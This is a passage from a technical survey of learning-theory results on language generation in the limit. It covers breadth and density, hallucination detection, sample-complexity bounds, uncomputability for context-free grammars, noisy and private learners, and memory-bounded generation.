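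A learner's output can have high density and still have large gaps. If a learner outputs every number except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for each k, its output has density 1 but omits longer and longer stretches. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure the share of each long window that the learner outputs, a quantity called lower Banach density. For some countable classes, every learner that is eventually correct must leave arbitrarily large windows almost empty. A sequel, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei 2026), determines the best achievable value for each target when the strings lie on a line. Every value from 0 to 1/2 occurs for some class and target, and one learner can achieve the best value for all targets in a class at once. If the strings are points in a space of two or more dimensions, as in the embeddings that language models use, a learner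 that does best on one target may have to do worse on another.

### Generation and false statements

For a language model, the target can be the set of all true statements, so that any output outside it is a hallucination. A model that has learned only from true statements then cannot, in general, generate every true statement and no false ones. It can eventually avoid false statements if it omits some true ones. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that adding labelled false statements makes exact breadth possible for every countable class, as one would expect, since they turn the text into an informant.

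In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study whether an algorithm could at least detect hallucinations. Their detector reads a text for the target K and can check whether any given string belongs to G, the set of the model's possible outputs. After each example it guesses whether G lies entirely inside K, and its guesses must eventually be right and stay right. They prove that such a detector exists for a countable class if and only if the class is identifiable.

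We can turn a learner that identifies K into a detector by checking more and more strings of G against the learner's current guess. Conversely, given a detector, we can run it on each language in the list as if that language were a model's output, and guess the first language that contains all the examples and that the detector currently classifies as free of hallucinations. Every wrong language before K eventually fails one of these two tests, so this procedure identifies K.

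To illustrate the difficulty, Karbasi and colleagues use a class whose i-th language contains all multiples of i, and they mistakenly say that no detector exists for it. The smallest number in the i-th language is i, which eventually appears in the text, so the class is identifiable and, by their own theorem, has a detector.

With labelled examples, detection is possible for every countable class. The detector reports no hallucinations until the informant labels some string in G as outside K. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is rather indirect, because the informant eventually labels every string, which no group of human raters could do.

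The negative result also concerns a very strong form of detection, in which the detector must judge an infinite set of outputs as a whole. A detector that judged one statement at a time could answer "false" until the statement appeared in the text, and in the limit it would be right about every statement. It would be useless in practice, because it would reject every true statement it had not yet read. A practical detector can also consult sources or run calculations, which the theorem does not cover.

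### How many examples are enough

For a finite class, a learner can generate correctly after a fixed number of different examples. Consider every group of languages in the class that have only finitely many strings in common, and let m be the largest number of strings that any of these groups shares. After m + 1 different examples, the languages containing every example have more than m strings in common, so they must share infinitely many. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner for finite classes then outputs these shared strings and needs no further examples.

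Identification has no such deadline, even when the only two candidate languages are all strings of a's and the even-length strings of a's, because the first odd-length string can come arbitrarily late. A learner that only has to generate can output even-length strings from the start, since they belong to both languages.

Some infinite classes also have a uniform deadline. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), by Li, Raman and Tewari, shows that a class has one exactly when its closure dimension is finite. The closure dimension is the largest number d of different examples for which the languages containing all of them can have only finitely many strings in common. If it is finite, d + 1 different examples are always enough and, in the worst case, necessary. The class built from finite exceptions and multiples of powers of two has no largest d, because any sample might consist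 entirely of exceptions.

Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that every countable class has a weaker kind of bound, which depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. The learner doesn't know the target, so it cannot use this bound to tell when it has finished. Testing which strings belong to which languages is not always enough to achieve the bound, even for a class of two languages, because such tests can't determine whether the two share infinitely many strings. Kalavasis and colleagues report that when the examples are random, the probability of an invalid output can fall exponentially for every countable class, but the constants depend on the unknown distribution.

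Even where a uniform bound exists, there may be no algorithm that computes it. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove this for pairs of context-free grammars. They turn a Turing machine into two grammars, each of which checks every second step of a computation record. Every second snapshot of the machine is written backwards so that a stack can match it with its neighbour. Only a complete and correct record belongs to both languages. Each snapshot may end in either of two markers, so if the machine halts after t steps, the languages share exactly 2^t strings. A text could begin with all of these, and after that no new string would be certain to belong to the target language. A computable bound on the number of examples would therefore give a computable limit on how long the machine can run before halting, which would solve the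 halting problem.

The construction also works with deterministic pushdown automata, for which equivalence is decidable. So being able to decide whether two grammars are equivalent would not be enough to compute the deadline for generation, even though generation does not require comparing grammars.

For regular languages, the bound on the number of examples needed for generation is computable but enormous. If a class contains k languages, each recognized by a nondeterministic automaton with at most s states over two symbols, 2^(s^k) examples are enough, and Arenas and colleagues construct classes that need nearly as many. For two automata with ten states each, the bound is about 10^30. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) gives a far smaller bound for automata whose only cycles are loops from a state to itself. For two such automata with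 ten states each, it is 2^19, or 524,288.

When the learner must continue a given prompt, even a finite class of languages may have no bound on the number of strings it needs to see. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe two languages that both contain every string beginning with *a*, while one also contains the odd-length strings beginning with *b* and the other the even-length ones. A learner that has seen only strings beginning with *a*, however many, can't know how to continue the prompt *b*. Butoi and Cotterell redefine the task so that every finite class has a bound again.

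### Errors, privacy and limited memory

Every countable class can still be generated in the limit when the text contains finitely many errors. Adding every possible finite set of errors to every language gives another countable class, so it too can be generated in the limit. Once all the errors have appeared in the text, any new string from the enlarged language belongs to the target. For finite classes, Butoi and Cotterell show that k errors raise their upper bounds on the number of examples needed by at most k times the number of languages. For context-free languages, the number of examples needed remains uncomputable.

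*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) notes that if the text contains infinitely many errors, generation requires some restriction on the teacher. It measures these errors by the share of examples so far that lie outside the target. A constant share of one half is too much, because if the text alternates between strings of a's and strings of b's, either language could be the target and the other the noise.

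Strauss and colleagues instead allow errors in the output as long as their share tends to zero. A learner that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on meets this condition, although it never stops making errors. The relaxation matters when part of the language never appears in the text. If only 1% of the strings appear, the guaranteed density is 0.5% for a learner that must eventually stop making errors, but 99% for one that may continue to make them ever more rarely.

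A differentially private learner can generate from any countable class, although privacy makes identification from arbitrary texts impossible even for some pairs of languages. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that private generation is possible even if an attacker sees the learner's entire sequence of outputs. Privacy does increase the number of examples needed. Without it, a finite class with closure dimension d needs d + 1 examples. With it, some classes of k languages need on the order of d + k/ε, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy, and this is always enough up to logarithmic factors.

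*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees only the current example and has no memory of earlier ones, not even of how many there were. This learner can still generate from every countable class if it may output an infinite set of strings and each string appears only finitely often in the text.

One way to do this is to number all strings in advance. When the learner sees string number i, it goes through the first i languages in order. It keeps each language that contains the string and has infinitely many strings in common with all the languages already kept, then offers the strings that all the kept languages share. It can reject the target only if the current string is one of finitely many that the target shares with all the languages already kept. Only finitely many languages come before the target on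 the list, so this can happen for only finitely many strings, each of which eventually stops appearing.

If strings may recur forever, memoryless generation is possible only for classes in which one example is always enough for a learner with full memory. A memoryless learner also covers less of the target. For a class of five languages, it can guarantee that it will infinitely often offer a set with density 1/6 in the target, and for some classes this is the best possible. Remembering the last million examples does not improve this guarantee, because the teacher can separate the informative examples with long uninformative stretches. A learner that chooses which examples to keep can guarantee a density of 1/3 with one stored example, 1/2 with two and 1 with three.

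### Judging a generator

Generation in the limit removes two of the obstacles to applying Gold's criterion. A judge who can test whether a string belongs to the target language can check each output as it appears, without comparing grammars. An algorithm can always test membership when the target is context-free. The judge also doesn't have to decide which language a neural network's probabilities define, because only the strings the network produces are checked.

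The general theorem still gives no bound on when the last error occurs, and as with identification, no observer can tell from the outputs that it has passed. A judge who knows that the target belongs to a particular finite class could tell by computing the uniform bound for that class. A network of fixed size can represent only finitely many languages, but they can't serve as this class because the target may not be among them.

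A trained network also differs from the learner in the theorem, which keeps reading examples and correcting itself. If a network with fixed weights outputs an invalid string once in a million times, it will keep doing so, and it therefore fails both the original criterion and the relaxed one of Strauss and colleagues, however useful it may be. But a program that endlessly prints "one is a number", "two is a number" and so on does generate English in the limit.
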